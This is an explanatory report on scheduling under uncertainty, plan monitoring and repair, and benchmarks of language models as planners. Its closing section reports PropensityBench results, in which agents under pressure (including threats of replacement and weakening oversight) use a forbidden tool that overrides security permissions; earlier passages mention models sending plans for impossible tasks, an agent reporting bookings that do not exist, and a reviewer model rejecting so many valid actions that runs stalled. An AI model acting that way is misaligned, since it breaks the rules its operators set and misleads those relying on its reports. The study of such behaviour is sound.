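A program checks whether the limits are compatible by treating each one as an arrow of length *c* from *X* to *Y* and looking for loops whose total length is negative, since such a loop is a contradiction. With fixed 30-minute loads, putting van A first creates one, because van B's limits (at least 30 and at most 15 minutes after 8:00) add up to 0 ≤ −15. A scheduler has to choose the order before the program can test the times.

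If there are no negative loops, the shortest paths between points give the window for each event. Let *Z* be 8:00 and D(*X*, *Y*) the shortest distance from *X* to *Y*. The window for *X* runs from −D(*X*, *Z*) to D(*Z*, *X*). If loads are fixed and van B goes first, van B can start loading between 8:00 and 8:15, and van A between 8:30 and 8:45. If van B starts at 8:10, van A's window shrinks to 8:40–8:45. *Dynamic Controllability of STNUs* (Hunsberger, 2013) explains that staff or software can carry out any consistent network by choosing times as they go and updating the windows after each event. A timetable with one fixed time per event would lose that flexibility.

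This works only if somebody can choose the time of every event. The loaders choose when a load starts but not when it ends. A simple temporal network with uncertainty (STNU) marks the time between the two as contingent, meaning that the duration will fall within stated bounds, here 30 to 45 minutes, but nobody at the depot controls it.

### Fixed times, observed events and forecasts

Whether a plan with contingent durations can work depends on what people will know when they make each decision. A network is strongly controllable if one schedule fixed in advance meets every limit, however long the contingent actions take. It is dynamically controllable if people can always meet the limits by basing each decision only on what has already happened. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) describes a third property, weak controllability, which requires only that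 some schedule meets the limits for each combination of durations, provided the durations are known before scheduling begins.

| Requirement | Times fixed in advance | Decisions based on events so far | All durations known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to both clinics by 10:15, loading from 7:45 | Works | Works | Works |
| Deliver to both clinics by 10:15, loading from 8:00 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
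| Call a technician within 10 minutes after a load ends | Fails | Works | Works |
| Call a technician 5 to 10 minutes before a load ends | Fails | Fails | Works |

With the 7:45 start, the depot can use an ordinary timetable in which van A starts loading at 8:30 and leaves at 9:15. If the depot starts at 8:00 instead, two 45-minute loads would cause a delay even with a perfect forecast, though the forecast would let the depot warn the clinic.

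Now suppose a technician has to inspect van B's refrigeration unit, and the depot must call her within 10 minutes after loading ends. Loading starts at 8:00, so it ends between 8:30 and 8:45. If it ends at 8:30, the depot must call by 8:40, but if it ends at 8:45, the depot can't call before then. No fixed time works in both cases, but the depot can meet the requirement by having a loader call when the last box is in.

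If the technician instead needs the call 5 to 10 minutes before loading ends, the loader can't wait until the end to call. The call must come between 8:20 and 8:25 if loading will end at 8:30, and between 8:35 and 8:40 if it will end at 8:45. The loader therefore has to decide by 8:25 whether to call, but nothing in the model so far distinguishes a short load from a long one. The depot needs a forecast that narrows the end of loading to a five-minute range, early enough to make the call. An earlier event might also work as a signal. If loaders always start the last pallet 5 to 10 minutes before they finish, the loader can call when starting that pallet.

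Morris, Muscettola and Vidal considered dynamic controllability the most useful of these properties, but it had been the hardest to analyse. They found an efficient test for it and showed how to carry out a network that passes. The test's running time could still grow with the size of the numbers in the network, so measuring the same plan in seconds instead of minutes might slow the test down. Morris and Muscettola removed that dependence in *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* (2005).

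The test is attractive to factories, which often have to promise delivery dates even though processing times vary. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) proposes using constraint programming to find a good schedule in advance and an STNU to adjust its times during production. If the network passes the test, the factory can meet every timing limit as long as all durations stay within their bounds. At the depot, a 50-minute load would exceed the upper bound, so this guarantee would no longer apply. The depot could raise the bound, but it would have to open two minutes earlier for each minute added, because van A waits for two loads.

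The test also assumes the person making a decision knows what has happened. Casanova, Pralet and colleagues study missions with intermittent communications in *Solving Dynamic Controllability Problem of Multi-Agent Plans with Uncertainty*, where each agent has to act on its own local view. The depot would have a similar problem if a loader saw loading finish but a clerk in another building had to call the technician. The plan would then need to include a message from the loader to the clerk, with its own range of possible delays.

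Sometimes an observation changes which tasks are necessary as well as when they happen. A blood test, for example, might determine whether a patient needs a scan before treatment, and the plan has to meet its deadlines whatever the result. In *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty*, Hunsberger, Posenato and Combi (2012) extend simple temporal networks with uncertainty to include such conditions. Attempts to automate business and medical-treatment processes prompted their work.

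### Monitoring the conditions that later steps need

Much of what goes wrong on a given day has no effect on the plan, so execution monitoring starts from the conditions that the remaining steps need. *Repairing Plans On-the-fly*, by Drabble, Dalton and Tate, describes the table of these conditions kept by O-Plan, the Edinburgh planner. Each entry records a fact, the step that should make it true and the later step that relies on it. In the depot's plan, "medicines in van A" would have to stay true from the end of loading until unloading at the clinic.

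When a step finished without its expected effect, O-Plan looked for entries that relied on that effect:

1. If there were none, it ignored the failure.
2. If another step listed in the entry had also supplied the fact, it relied on that step instead.
3. Otherwise, it looked elsewhere in the plan for a step that could supply the fact, or added a short repair plan.

In a demonstration based on the Pacifica evacuation, a truck carrying evacuees broke down. One way to repair the plan was to send a crew with a tow truck. When there was too little time for that, the evacuees could be moved by helicopter or in a different truck. A burst tyre needed only a roadside repair, which delayed the truck by a fixed amount of time. O-Plan treated unexpected events, such as a landslide that closed a road, like actions that had already happened. It added them to the plan even if they affected no remaining step,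 because they might matter after a later change.

Deadlines can be monitored by working backwards from the delivery time. For van A, this gives a latest time for each stage.

| Event | Latest time that guarantees delivery by 10:15 | Latest time at which delivery by 10:15 is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Van B leaves the bay | 8:30 | 8:45 |
| Van A leaves the depot | 9:15 | 9:15 |
| Van A reaches the clinic | 10:15 | 10:15 |

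If the first load ends at 8:45, 90 minutes before the deadline, van A has no slack left. It can arrive on time only if its own load takes the minimum 30 minutes. A dispatcher who waits for the clinic to report a missed delivery learns of the problem 90 minutes later.

It is harder to decide when an alarm should sound if the first load ends between 8:30 and 8:45. If that load takes *x* minutes, the chance that van A will be on time is (45 − *x*)/15, which is two in three after a 35-minute load and one in three after a 40-minute load. An alarm that sounded as soon as on-time delivery was no longer guaranteed would go off almost every morning, and half the time van A would arrive on time anyway. Staff would probably learn to ignore it. An alarm that sounded only if van B was still loading at about 8:37 would go off on half of mornings, and van A would be late on three out of four of those, but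 the alarm would miss a quarter of the late deliveries. The depot has to weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from finding out late.

An alarm also needs observations to trigger it. Micalizio and Torasso study teams of agents whose actions can't all be confirmed as they happen. Their method leaves an action's outcome undecided until certain later actions make it possible to infer it. If nobody checks the boxes as they go into van A, nobody may notice a wrong box until the clinic unloads it. Scanning each box at the depot would take time, but staff would find the mistake while they could still correct it.

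Monitoring can reveal spare time as well as delays. Agrawal, Chi and colleagues describe a scheduler for a Mars rover that makes a new schedule when activities end early or late (*Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Integrated Planning, Acting, and Execution*, 2019, edited by Roberts, Vaquero and colleagues). In their example, a set of pictures can take 100, 200 or 400 seconds, depending on the area it covers. The scheduler can't undo a choice within a run, so the designers reserve time and energy for later mandatory work. The scheduler may choose a larger set only if that leaves the reserve intact, which is more likely when an earlier activity finishes early.

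### Replanning or repairing the plan

Suppose the first load does end at 8:45. The depot could repair the plan by loading only clinic A's urgent medicines, which takes 15 minutes, and sending the rest in the afternoon. The van would arrive at 10:00 and nobody else's morning would change. Replanning the whole day might save some driving in the afternoon but give several drivers different rounds.

Changing an old plan is not guaranteed to take less computation than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved this in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* for the problem of finding a plan that reaches the new goal and keeps at least *k* steps of the old plan. In general, this problem is PSPACE-complete, just like planning from scratch. In some special cases, a program can find a new plan quickly, but finding one that keeps enough of the old steps is NP-complete, even when the starting situation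 is identical and the goals differ by a single fact. The requirement to keep old steps makes the problem harder because the planner has to work out which of them can be kept together as well as how to reach the goal.

Tests on particular problems have been more favourable to repair. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) adapted an existing planner to repair plans and compared it with replanning. The repaired plans stayed closer to the originals, and the planner could find them more efficiently. This is compatible with Nebel and Koehler's proofs, which concern the worst case when a planner must keep as much of the old plan as possible. A practical repair program can keep whatever is convenient. Nebel and Koehler advised requiring a planner to keep the maximum number of steps only when an organisation needs to preserve what it has already arranged, not to save computing time.

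Fox and colleagues measured stability by the distance between the old plan and the new one, which is the number of actions that appear in only one of them. If the new plan drops two actions and adds three, the distance is five. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* describes how to find a repair with the smallest possible distance by turning the repair into an ordinary planning problem that penalises each added or dropped action.

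Counting the actions that differ between two plans can miss what matters to the people involved. Suppose the planned road to clinic A closes. The booked driver could take a different road in the same van, or a second driver could make the trip in another van. Each option removes one driving action and adds another, so each has a distance of two. But the second driver may have been due to collect a patient in that van. Babli and colleagues instead compare the objects that two plans use, so that repairs use resources already booked where possible. In their tests, agents that repaired plans this way caused fewer revisions to other agents' plans when failures were avoidable, and caused less lost time when failures were unavoidable.

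An organisation can include the disruption from changing a plan in the planner's objective. Suppose a full replan saves 10 minutes of driving but changes four drivers' shifts. If the depot counts each changed shift as five minutes of driving, the changes add up to 20 minutes and the old shifts should stay. The new plan is better if each change counts as less than two and a half minutes. *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* gives a similar reason for keeping a plan largely intact, which is that dropping an action already on the schedule may cost extra. The disruption to staff probably depends on how much notice they get. A driver who hears on Monday about a change on Friday can rearrange childcare, while one who hears at 8:45 about a change at 9:00 may not be able to. A fixed penalty per changed shift would count both changes the same.

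Repair programs also differ in what they accept as a repair. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) examines three that work with hierarchical plans. One, REWRITE, requires the whole plan, including completed steps, to follow the standard methods in its library. If staff have done two steps of a three-step procedure and the third becomes impossible, REWRITE accepts a restart with another method only if the library allows those two steps followed by that method. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER accept the restart without this condition.

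SHOPFIXER also checks that the conditions for choosing each method still hold, whereas IPyHOPPER checks only that each action is possible. Suppose a hospital's rules permit delivery by its own van only while a licensed pharmacist is on duty, and the pharmacist goes home ill. If the rule is attached only to the method, IPyHOPPER may keep the delivery because the van can still drive. SHOPFIXER would treat the rest of the plan as broken. An organisation that buys software with a "repair" function needs to know whether it checks the conditions for methods or only those for actions. In tests on three standard planning problems, REWRITE was often the slowest because it replanned so much.

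### The time that approval takes

Human approval is an action that takes time. It requires a finished plan and an available approver, and its effect is permission to go ahead. In the original clinic example, with 30-minute loads, both deliveries have 15 minutes of slack. If a manager receives the plan at 8:00 and reviews it for 10 minutes before loading can start, both vans arrive at 10:10, with five minutes to spare. If the review takes 20 minutes, both arrive late, at 10:20.

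When loads vary between 30 and 45 minutes, the 10-minute review causes much more lateness. The chance that van A is late rises from 50% to about 94%, and van B, which was never late before, is late on two mornings out of three. A reviewer who sees only the fixed-duration schedule would think there was time to spare.

The depot could hold the review the evening before, but the manager wouldn't yet know about the next morning's roadworks. It could also use Tate's idea of authorising a plan in phases. Van B loads first in the better order, so the manager could authorise its load at 8:00 and review the rest while the loaders work. A 20-minute review would finish at 8:20, before van A needs the bay, and would use no slack. However, the manager could no longer change which van loads first.

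Review times vary too. If the manager may take two to 20 minutes to reply, the planner should treat approval as a contingent action and make a plan that works even with a 20-minute wait. It also needs a rule for when no reply comes. Loading a routine delivery may be a reasonable default, but paying an unusual invoice probably isn't.

On average, the review saves *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that a plan contains a serious error, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches it and *L* is the loss avoided by catching it. If one plan in 50 has an error that would cost £2,000, and reviewers catch half of these errors, each review saves an average of £20. If the delay costs more than that, the depot would do better to shorten the review, move it or reserve it for riskier plans. The calculation leaves out good plans that reviewers reject by mistake, which would lower the review's value.

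There is even less time when a plan has already failed. The 8:45 alarm comes 90 minutes before the deadline, but van A needs 60 minutes to drive to the clinic and 15 to load the urgent medicines. That leaves 15 minutes to find the repair, approve it and tell the staff. The situation can change again in that time, so the longer a reviewer takes, the more likely it is that the approved repair will no longer fit. Drabble and colleagues assumed that execution would not move so fast that the planner's information about it became badly out of date, but this assumption is harder to satisfy when an airline has hundreds of crews out of place.

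### Plans that look faster than they are

A plan checker recalculates a plan from the numbers in its model, so it can't detect an error that comes from using those numbers to choose the plan. Suppose a planner produces ten plans that would each really take 120 minutes. Their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The planner recommends the plan with the lowest estimate. On average, the lowest of ten such errors is about 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen plan's estimate is about 105 minutes, although the plan will take 120. The checker gets the same estimate because it adds up the same durations.

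Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page, three options have equal value, and the best-looking one appears 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The effect grows as more plans are considered. With 100 equally fast plans in the depot's example, the plan that looks fastest would look about 25 minutes faster than it is. An error that shifts every estimate equally, such as a wrong driving time for a road that every plan uses, doesn't contribute because it doesn't affect which plan looks best.

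The effect shrinks when some plans really are much better than others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) reports that with three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart, while the chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than it first appeared. An organisation is therefore most exposed when its planner is choosing among many plans of similar quality. The choice itself matters least then, but a manager may promise a delivery time or remove slack based on the winning estimate.

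Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what past experience suggests. In a simple version, if similar plans take *m* minutes on average, the adjusted estimate is

*m* + *k* × (estimate − *m*), where *k* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true durations and σ is the standard deviation of the estimation errors. If the average is 120 minutes and both standard deviations are 10, *k* is one half and an estimate of 105 becomes 112.5. If all the plans have the same true duration, τ is zero and the adjusted estimate is 120. The adjustment changes the promised time but not the choice of plan when every estimate is equally reliable. If some estimates are less reliable, such as those for a route that nobody has driven before, the adjustment pulls them further towards the average and may change which plan is chosen.

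### Effects missing from the model

The other error arises when an action has an effect that the model omits. Under the STRIPS rule, any fact that an action doesn't delete stays true. Suppose loading a van at the side door blocks the ambulance entrance, but the modeller listed only the effect on the medicines. The model will still contain "ambulance entrance clear" after loading starts, so a checker that tests for this fact will pass the plan.

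Optimisation can make such effects more common. If using the side door saves two minutes and has no recorded drawback, a planner that minimises time will use it whenever it can. A person planning by hand might have avoided the side door without thinking to write down why.

Babli and colleagues study what happens when an agent repairs its own plan and unknowingly disrupts others who share the same vehicles or rooms. Their method depends on agents sharing information about these resources and recording in the plan which ones they have booked. It can't protect an arrangement that nobody recorded, such as a porter's habit of borrowing a van at 9:30.

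Execution monitoring may miss these effects as well. A monitor that tracks only the conditions the remaining steps need won't track the ambulance entrance, because the medicine delivery doesn't depend on it. To find the problem, the depot has to collect information from outside the plan, for example by asking the ambulance crews or giving them a way to stop a load. It can then add the missing effect to the model, and the planner and the checker will take it into account the next morning.

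## Benchmark tests of planners and language models

A planning benchmark is a collection of tasks that researchers have already modelled, each as a PDDL domain and problem. Competing planners attempt the same tasks within set limits on time and memory. A plan checker then tests each answer. The usual one is VAL, which Richard Howey and Derek Long described in 2003. It rejects a plan with one impossible step, even if every other step is valid. The score is usually the number of tasks with an accepted plan.

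In a benchmark, the planning model is correct by definition. The medicine depot can therefore use a score to judge how often a planner produces valid plans from a given model, but not to check whether the depot's own figures are right. Nobody has to read the plans before the checker tests them, so a score also doesn't measure whether a dispatcher would notice a faulty plan.

The score is zero whether a system returns no plan or an invalid one, but the two failures are not equally serious. A search planner that runs out of time returns nothing, so the dispatcher knows at once that there is no plan. A language model that fails may instead return an invalid plan that looks like any other, and a depot without a plan checker might load its vans according to it.

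### The first language-model results

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a test set that became standard in the early debate about whether language models can plan. Its best-known tasks come from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand restacks blocks one at a time. These tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues noted in *Planetarium* (2024) that GPT-4 reached only 35% accuracy on simple planning problems.

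A new group of reasoning models did much better, including OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They were still unreliable on larger tasks and on tasks with disguised names. o1-preview recognised impossible Blocksworld tasks only 27% of the time, according to the review of earlier work in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026).

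### Frontier models against competition winners

The most demanding comparison so far is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which appeared in November 2025 and has since been updated with newer models. It uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, running a lift, making sandwiches for children with allergies, coordinating planetary rovers and delivering packages by vehicle. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that the tasks had appeared in a language model's training data. The tasks were also far larger than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

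Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no access to tools, so it couldn't run a planner. Three model-based planners served as the comparison: LAMA, a common baseline, and two competition winners, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Any plan that VAL accepted counted, regardless of length.

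The researchers then ran every task again, replacing names such as "truck" and "drive" with random strings but leaving the structure of the task unchanged. A search planner never uses the meaning of a name, so its score can't change.

| Planner | Tasks solved out of 360 | With disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
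| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is too large to be chance, so results from 2023 are a poor guide to current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is much less certain, because it is 11 tasks and each task was attempted only once. Another run might reverse it.

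Results also varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, while the best of the three search planners solved 31. On the rover tasks, in which several vehicles collect samples and send back data, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Gemini was also slightly behind on package delivery, with 30 against 33. An organisation choosing between the two types of planner would learn more from the results in the domain closest to its own work than from the overall ranking.

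With the names disguised, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 about two-fifths fewer, so both had relied heavily on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified the puzzle from its structure alone, which means it may have been recalling solutions from training. But it did this in only four of the eight domains, and it solved seven fewer tasks in those four and seven fewer in the others, so recognising the puzzle doesn't seem to explain its score. A depot whose database calls its vans and loading jobs "X47" and "P9" may therefore get worse plans from some language models than one that uses plain words.

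The comparison leaves out much of what makes the depot's morning hard to plan. Its tasks have no durations, deadlines or numerical quantities, and a needlessly long plan scores as well as a short one. Corrêa and colleagues note that search planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan. The search planners also typically needed only seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

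One way to reduce that cost is to have the language model write a planning program once, then run that program every day. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write Python planners for eight domains. The system tested each program on training tasks, checked the plans with a validator, and gave the better programs back to GPT-4o to combine and improve. Writing a planner for one domain cost $1.82 on average, and the finished program took about half a second per task. The programs averaged 0.91 on a plan-quality score, against 0.93 for state-of-the-art planners with 30 minutes per task. Staff who can read Python can inspect such a program before anyone relies on it, but it is not guaranteed to produce a valid plan for a new task.

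### Impossible tasks and unchecked steps

Some benchmarks contain only solvable tasks, but organisations sometimes set tasks that cannot be done. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built 50 tasks in five domains and made ten of them unsolvable, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city. In one of their new domains, the planner assigns hospital patients to beds, subject to rules on wards and isolation, and every transfer leaves a dirty bed behind. In another, it distributes web traffic among servers of limited capacity. The language models received plain-English descriptions, while a hidden PDDL model determined whether each action was possible.

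This test used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all old models. The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning to test prompting methods designed for them. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what a 2026 model can do, and the comparison between two ways of working is more useful.

When language models wrote a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks. The best agent, which carried out one action at a time and could look up the current state at any point, solved 16. The agents didn't have to do worse, because they had more than enough steps to write a full plan and then carry it out. Most of the failed runs ended when the agent attempted an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that agents looked up the current state before only 7% of their actions.

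The rules were strict, since one impossible action ended the run. Office software might just return an error message and let the agent try again. Even so, the result supports Hellert and colleagues' case for writing a complete plan first in their accelerator system.

In one version, a second call to the same language model reviewed each action before it took effect. Success didn't improve for any model. The reviewer read the same history as the agent and couldn't look up the state, so it had no new information to help it find mistakes. It also rejected so many proposals that 15% of the runs on solvable tasks ran out of steps.

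On the unsolvable tasks, the models correctly reported that no plan existed in 32 of 360 attempts. Models that planned in advance made 22 of these reports, 13 of them on the same task, in which a robot had no free gripper to pick anything up. The models called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. They almost always produced a plan, whether or not a valid one existed. If both clinics were 90 minutes away, a scheduling solver that ran to the end would report that the depot couldn't meet both deadlines, while a language model with this tendency would probably send a schedule anyway.

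### Translations that solve the wrong problem

A language model that translates a request for a solver can misstate the goal or the starting situation, or omit a constraint such as the single loading bay. Suppose a manager types, "Take the insulin to clinic A and the dressings to clinic B, then bring the van back." If the translation omits the van's return, the solver will find a shorter plan that leaves the van at clinic B. If it lists the insulin as already in the van, the plan will skip loading it. Both translations are correctly written and solvable.

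Planetarium was the first large benchmark designed to catch translations that are valid PDDL but describe the wrong planning problem. It has 145,918 pairs of text descriptions and correct PDDL problems from three puzzle domains. When Zuo and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, 96.1% of its translations followed PDDL's grammar and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A test that only checked whether a solver could find a plan would have accepted the wrong translations that were solvable, which made up about 70% of the total.

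Comparing the text of two PDDL files doesn't settle whether they describe the same problem. One correct translation may state the goal as "insulin at clinic A", while another adds "van empty", which follows automatically if the insulin was the only cargo. Planetarium's program deals with this in stages:

1. It turns the initial state and the goal of each file into a network that links objects to the facts about them.
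2. It adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is met.
3. It looks for a way to pair the objects in one file with those in the other so that the two networks become identical.

The second stage depends on the rules of the domain, so Zuo and colleagues had to work out an efficient method for each of their three domains. The program also needs a correct translation to compare against, and a depot that already had one for that morning's deliveries would not need the language model to produce it.

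Newer models do far better on these puzzles. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 about 60 Planetarium tasks, along with the domain file and up to two chances to correct their work. The models' first drafts were right at least 93% of the time. After corrections, 93% to 98% of GPT-5.5's translations and all of Opus 4.7's were equivalent to the correct ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 24.8% because the sample was much smaller than the original benchmark. Rosa and colleagues also caution that many of the descriptions were quite formal and already close to the structure of PDDL.

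Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planners to test video games. People with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of them, without seeing the planning model. Six language models from 2025 had to translate only the goals into PDDL, since the game supplied the starting situation and an expert had written the rules. Their translations were correct 92% to 96% of the time.

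Half of those 90 goals were impossible to express in the planning model, and the correct response was to say so. Each language model instead wrote a goal for two to four of these 45. At the depot, a manager might ask for a driver who speaks Polish when the planning model has no information about languages. If the translation dropped this condition, the planner could produce a valid plan with any driver, and nothing in the plan would reveal the omission. An earlier version of the instructions led to many more such errors. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express and telling the language model to explain the problem when it found one.

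Writing the rules of the domain as well is a larger job. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 23 domains in which a language model must write both PDDL files from a description. Many different planning models could be correct, so the benchmark runs the resulting plans in a simulator that follows the original rules instead of comparing the files. If a translation omits the rule that two vans can't use one bay at the same time, the simulator will catch the error only when a plan breaks that rule. A task with only one van would leave the error undetected.

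### Adding durations, quantities and an objective

Rosa and colleagues also tested translations into PDDL 2.1, using 60 tasks about depots, drivers and rovers. Some tasks had actions with durations, others had quantities such as fuel or energy, and all stated something to minimise. The system accepted a translation if it was correctly written, a planner could solve it, VAL passed the plan, and a second language-model call judged the translation faithful to the description.

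| Language model | Accepted by the system | Exact match with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The ranges cover runs with and without a worked example. The gap between the columns is large partly because the matching test was strict. It ignored differences in object names, but it rejected translations with, for instance, an extra fact that made no difference to the task. The true share of faithful translations lies somewhere between the two columns.

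A closer look at 24 translations by GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, shows the errors in more detail. In one case, the description asked for a rover to collect a soil sample, send back the data and recharge as few times as possible. The translation had the right map, starting energy and goal, but no instruction to minimise anything. A planner could therefore return a plan with needless recharging, and VAL would accept it. A reviewer would see the rover collect the sample and send back the data as requested, and would have to check what the planner had tried to minimise to find the mistake.

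The language model that judged faithfulness had accepted this translation. It agreed with the researchers on 13 of the 24 cases, accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. It rejected one of the eight on the grounds that a crate couldn't be "clear" while resting on another crate, but in that domain "clear" means that nothing is on top. The researchers had picked the cases to cover different situations, so these numbers aren't error rates for ordinary use. They didn't report a similar audit for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. Still, the cases show that checking translations with a language model can add false alarms and still miss unfaithful translations.

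### Budgets outside the planning model

The designers of a travel-booking system described at a 2026 planning workshop deliberately left the budget out of the planning model. A conventional planner decides which flights, hotels and taxis to book and in what order. A language-model agent with access to the prices and the traveller's budget then makes each booking. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues argue that listing every airline, departure time and stopover would make the planning model too large to search.

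Dividing the work creates new ways to fail. If the planned flight is too expensive, the agent books a cheaper one, and the rest of the plan may no longer fit. The system then records the actual booking and replans the remaining items. Bookings can also clash in time, as when a taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in. The system then removes the latest booking and replans. If the agent fails to book anything, or reports a booking that doesn't exist, the system tries again.

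If an early flight leaves too little money for any hotel, someone would have to cancel the flight and start again. Daneshi and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A planner that knew even rough prices might have avoided the expensive flight. The case study reports no success rates, so it shows that the arrangement can work but not how often. Recovery also depends on another language-model agent, which updates the planning model after each booking. If that agent recorded the wrong hotel, the new plan would start from incorrect information about the trip.

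### Disruptions during execution

*From Failures to Supervision* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery directly in a benchmark called DynamicEnvPlan. A simulated robot does jobs such as cooking a sausage or cleaning tennis balls. While it works, the benchmark software moves an object, closes a door or makes an action fail, usually no more than twice per job. The language model chooses the robot's actions one at a time, using a camera image, a map and a record of its last five steps.

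The researchers compared large commercial models with a small one, Qwen3-VL-4B, before and after training it on examples of successful recovery. In the table, "recovery" is the share of failed steps after which the robot resumed work and finished the job. The safety score falls when the robot leaves a hazard, such as an appliance switched on.

| Language model | Jobs completed | Recovery | Safety score |
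|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 36% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 76% | 69% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 33% | 17% | 0.79 |

The test had only 21 combinations of job and room, so the difference between 67% and 76% is two jobs. The difference in recovery is more striking, but the small model was trained on disruptions from the same generator that produced the test, while the commercial models were not. The small model completed only a third of the few jobs in which both the task and the room were new to it. A depot could perhaps train a small planner similarly on simulated breakdowns and late loads, but it would have to test the planner separately on kinds of disruption that were not in its training.

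The ranking also depends on what the organisation values. GPT-5.4 came third on completed jobs, behind Opus 4.6 and the trained model, but had the best safety score.

Yuan and colleagues also tested how much the planner depended on its memory. Without the map and its record of where things were, the success rate fell from 67% to 52%. Without the record of the last five steps, it fell to zero. A camera image may show that a cupboard is closed, but not that the robot has just tried and failed to open it.

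## Simulated workplaces with deadlines, budgets and targets

A plan checker such as VAL rejects any plan that breaks a rule in its planning model, so a planner can't raise its benchmark score by breaking one. An AI agent at work may have its rules only as written instructions, and the software it uses may let it break them. For example, a depot could tell its agent never to give a driver a shift longer than nine hours, but connect it to a booking system that accepts ten-hour shifts. If two drivers called in sick, breaking the rule might be the easiest way to make every delivery on time.

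Researchers study this conflict in simulated workplaces. They give an agent a job, written rules, a multi-step task, and files or tools that respond to its actions. The software logs every action, so researchers can check both whether the agent finished the task and which rules it broke. If they counted only deliveries, the agent with the ten-hour shift would get a perfect score.

### When the permitted tool stops working

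*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios in which either of two tools would complete the agent's task. The instructions permit one tool, forbid the other and describe the harm the forbidden one would do. In one scenario, the agent needs to read some computer logs, and the forbidden tool gets access by overriding the system's security permissions. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. The depot's agent faces the same kind of choice between a safe method and a forbidden shortcut, though the stakes are much lower in a delivery schedule.

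During the test, the permitted tool never works. Each correct call returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool. It then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, the first from automated systems and the last from senior executives or board members. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. In another, the agent loses computing power and memory. In the other four, it is threatened with financial losses, threatened with replacement, offered more influence, or told that oversight is weakening. The agent has up to 12 turns after each message, and if it gives up, it receives the next one.

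The table shows how often six of the 12 language models used the forbidden tool. All 12 date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

| Language model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
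| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
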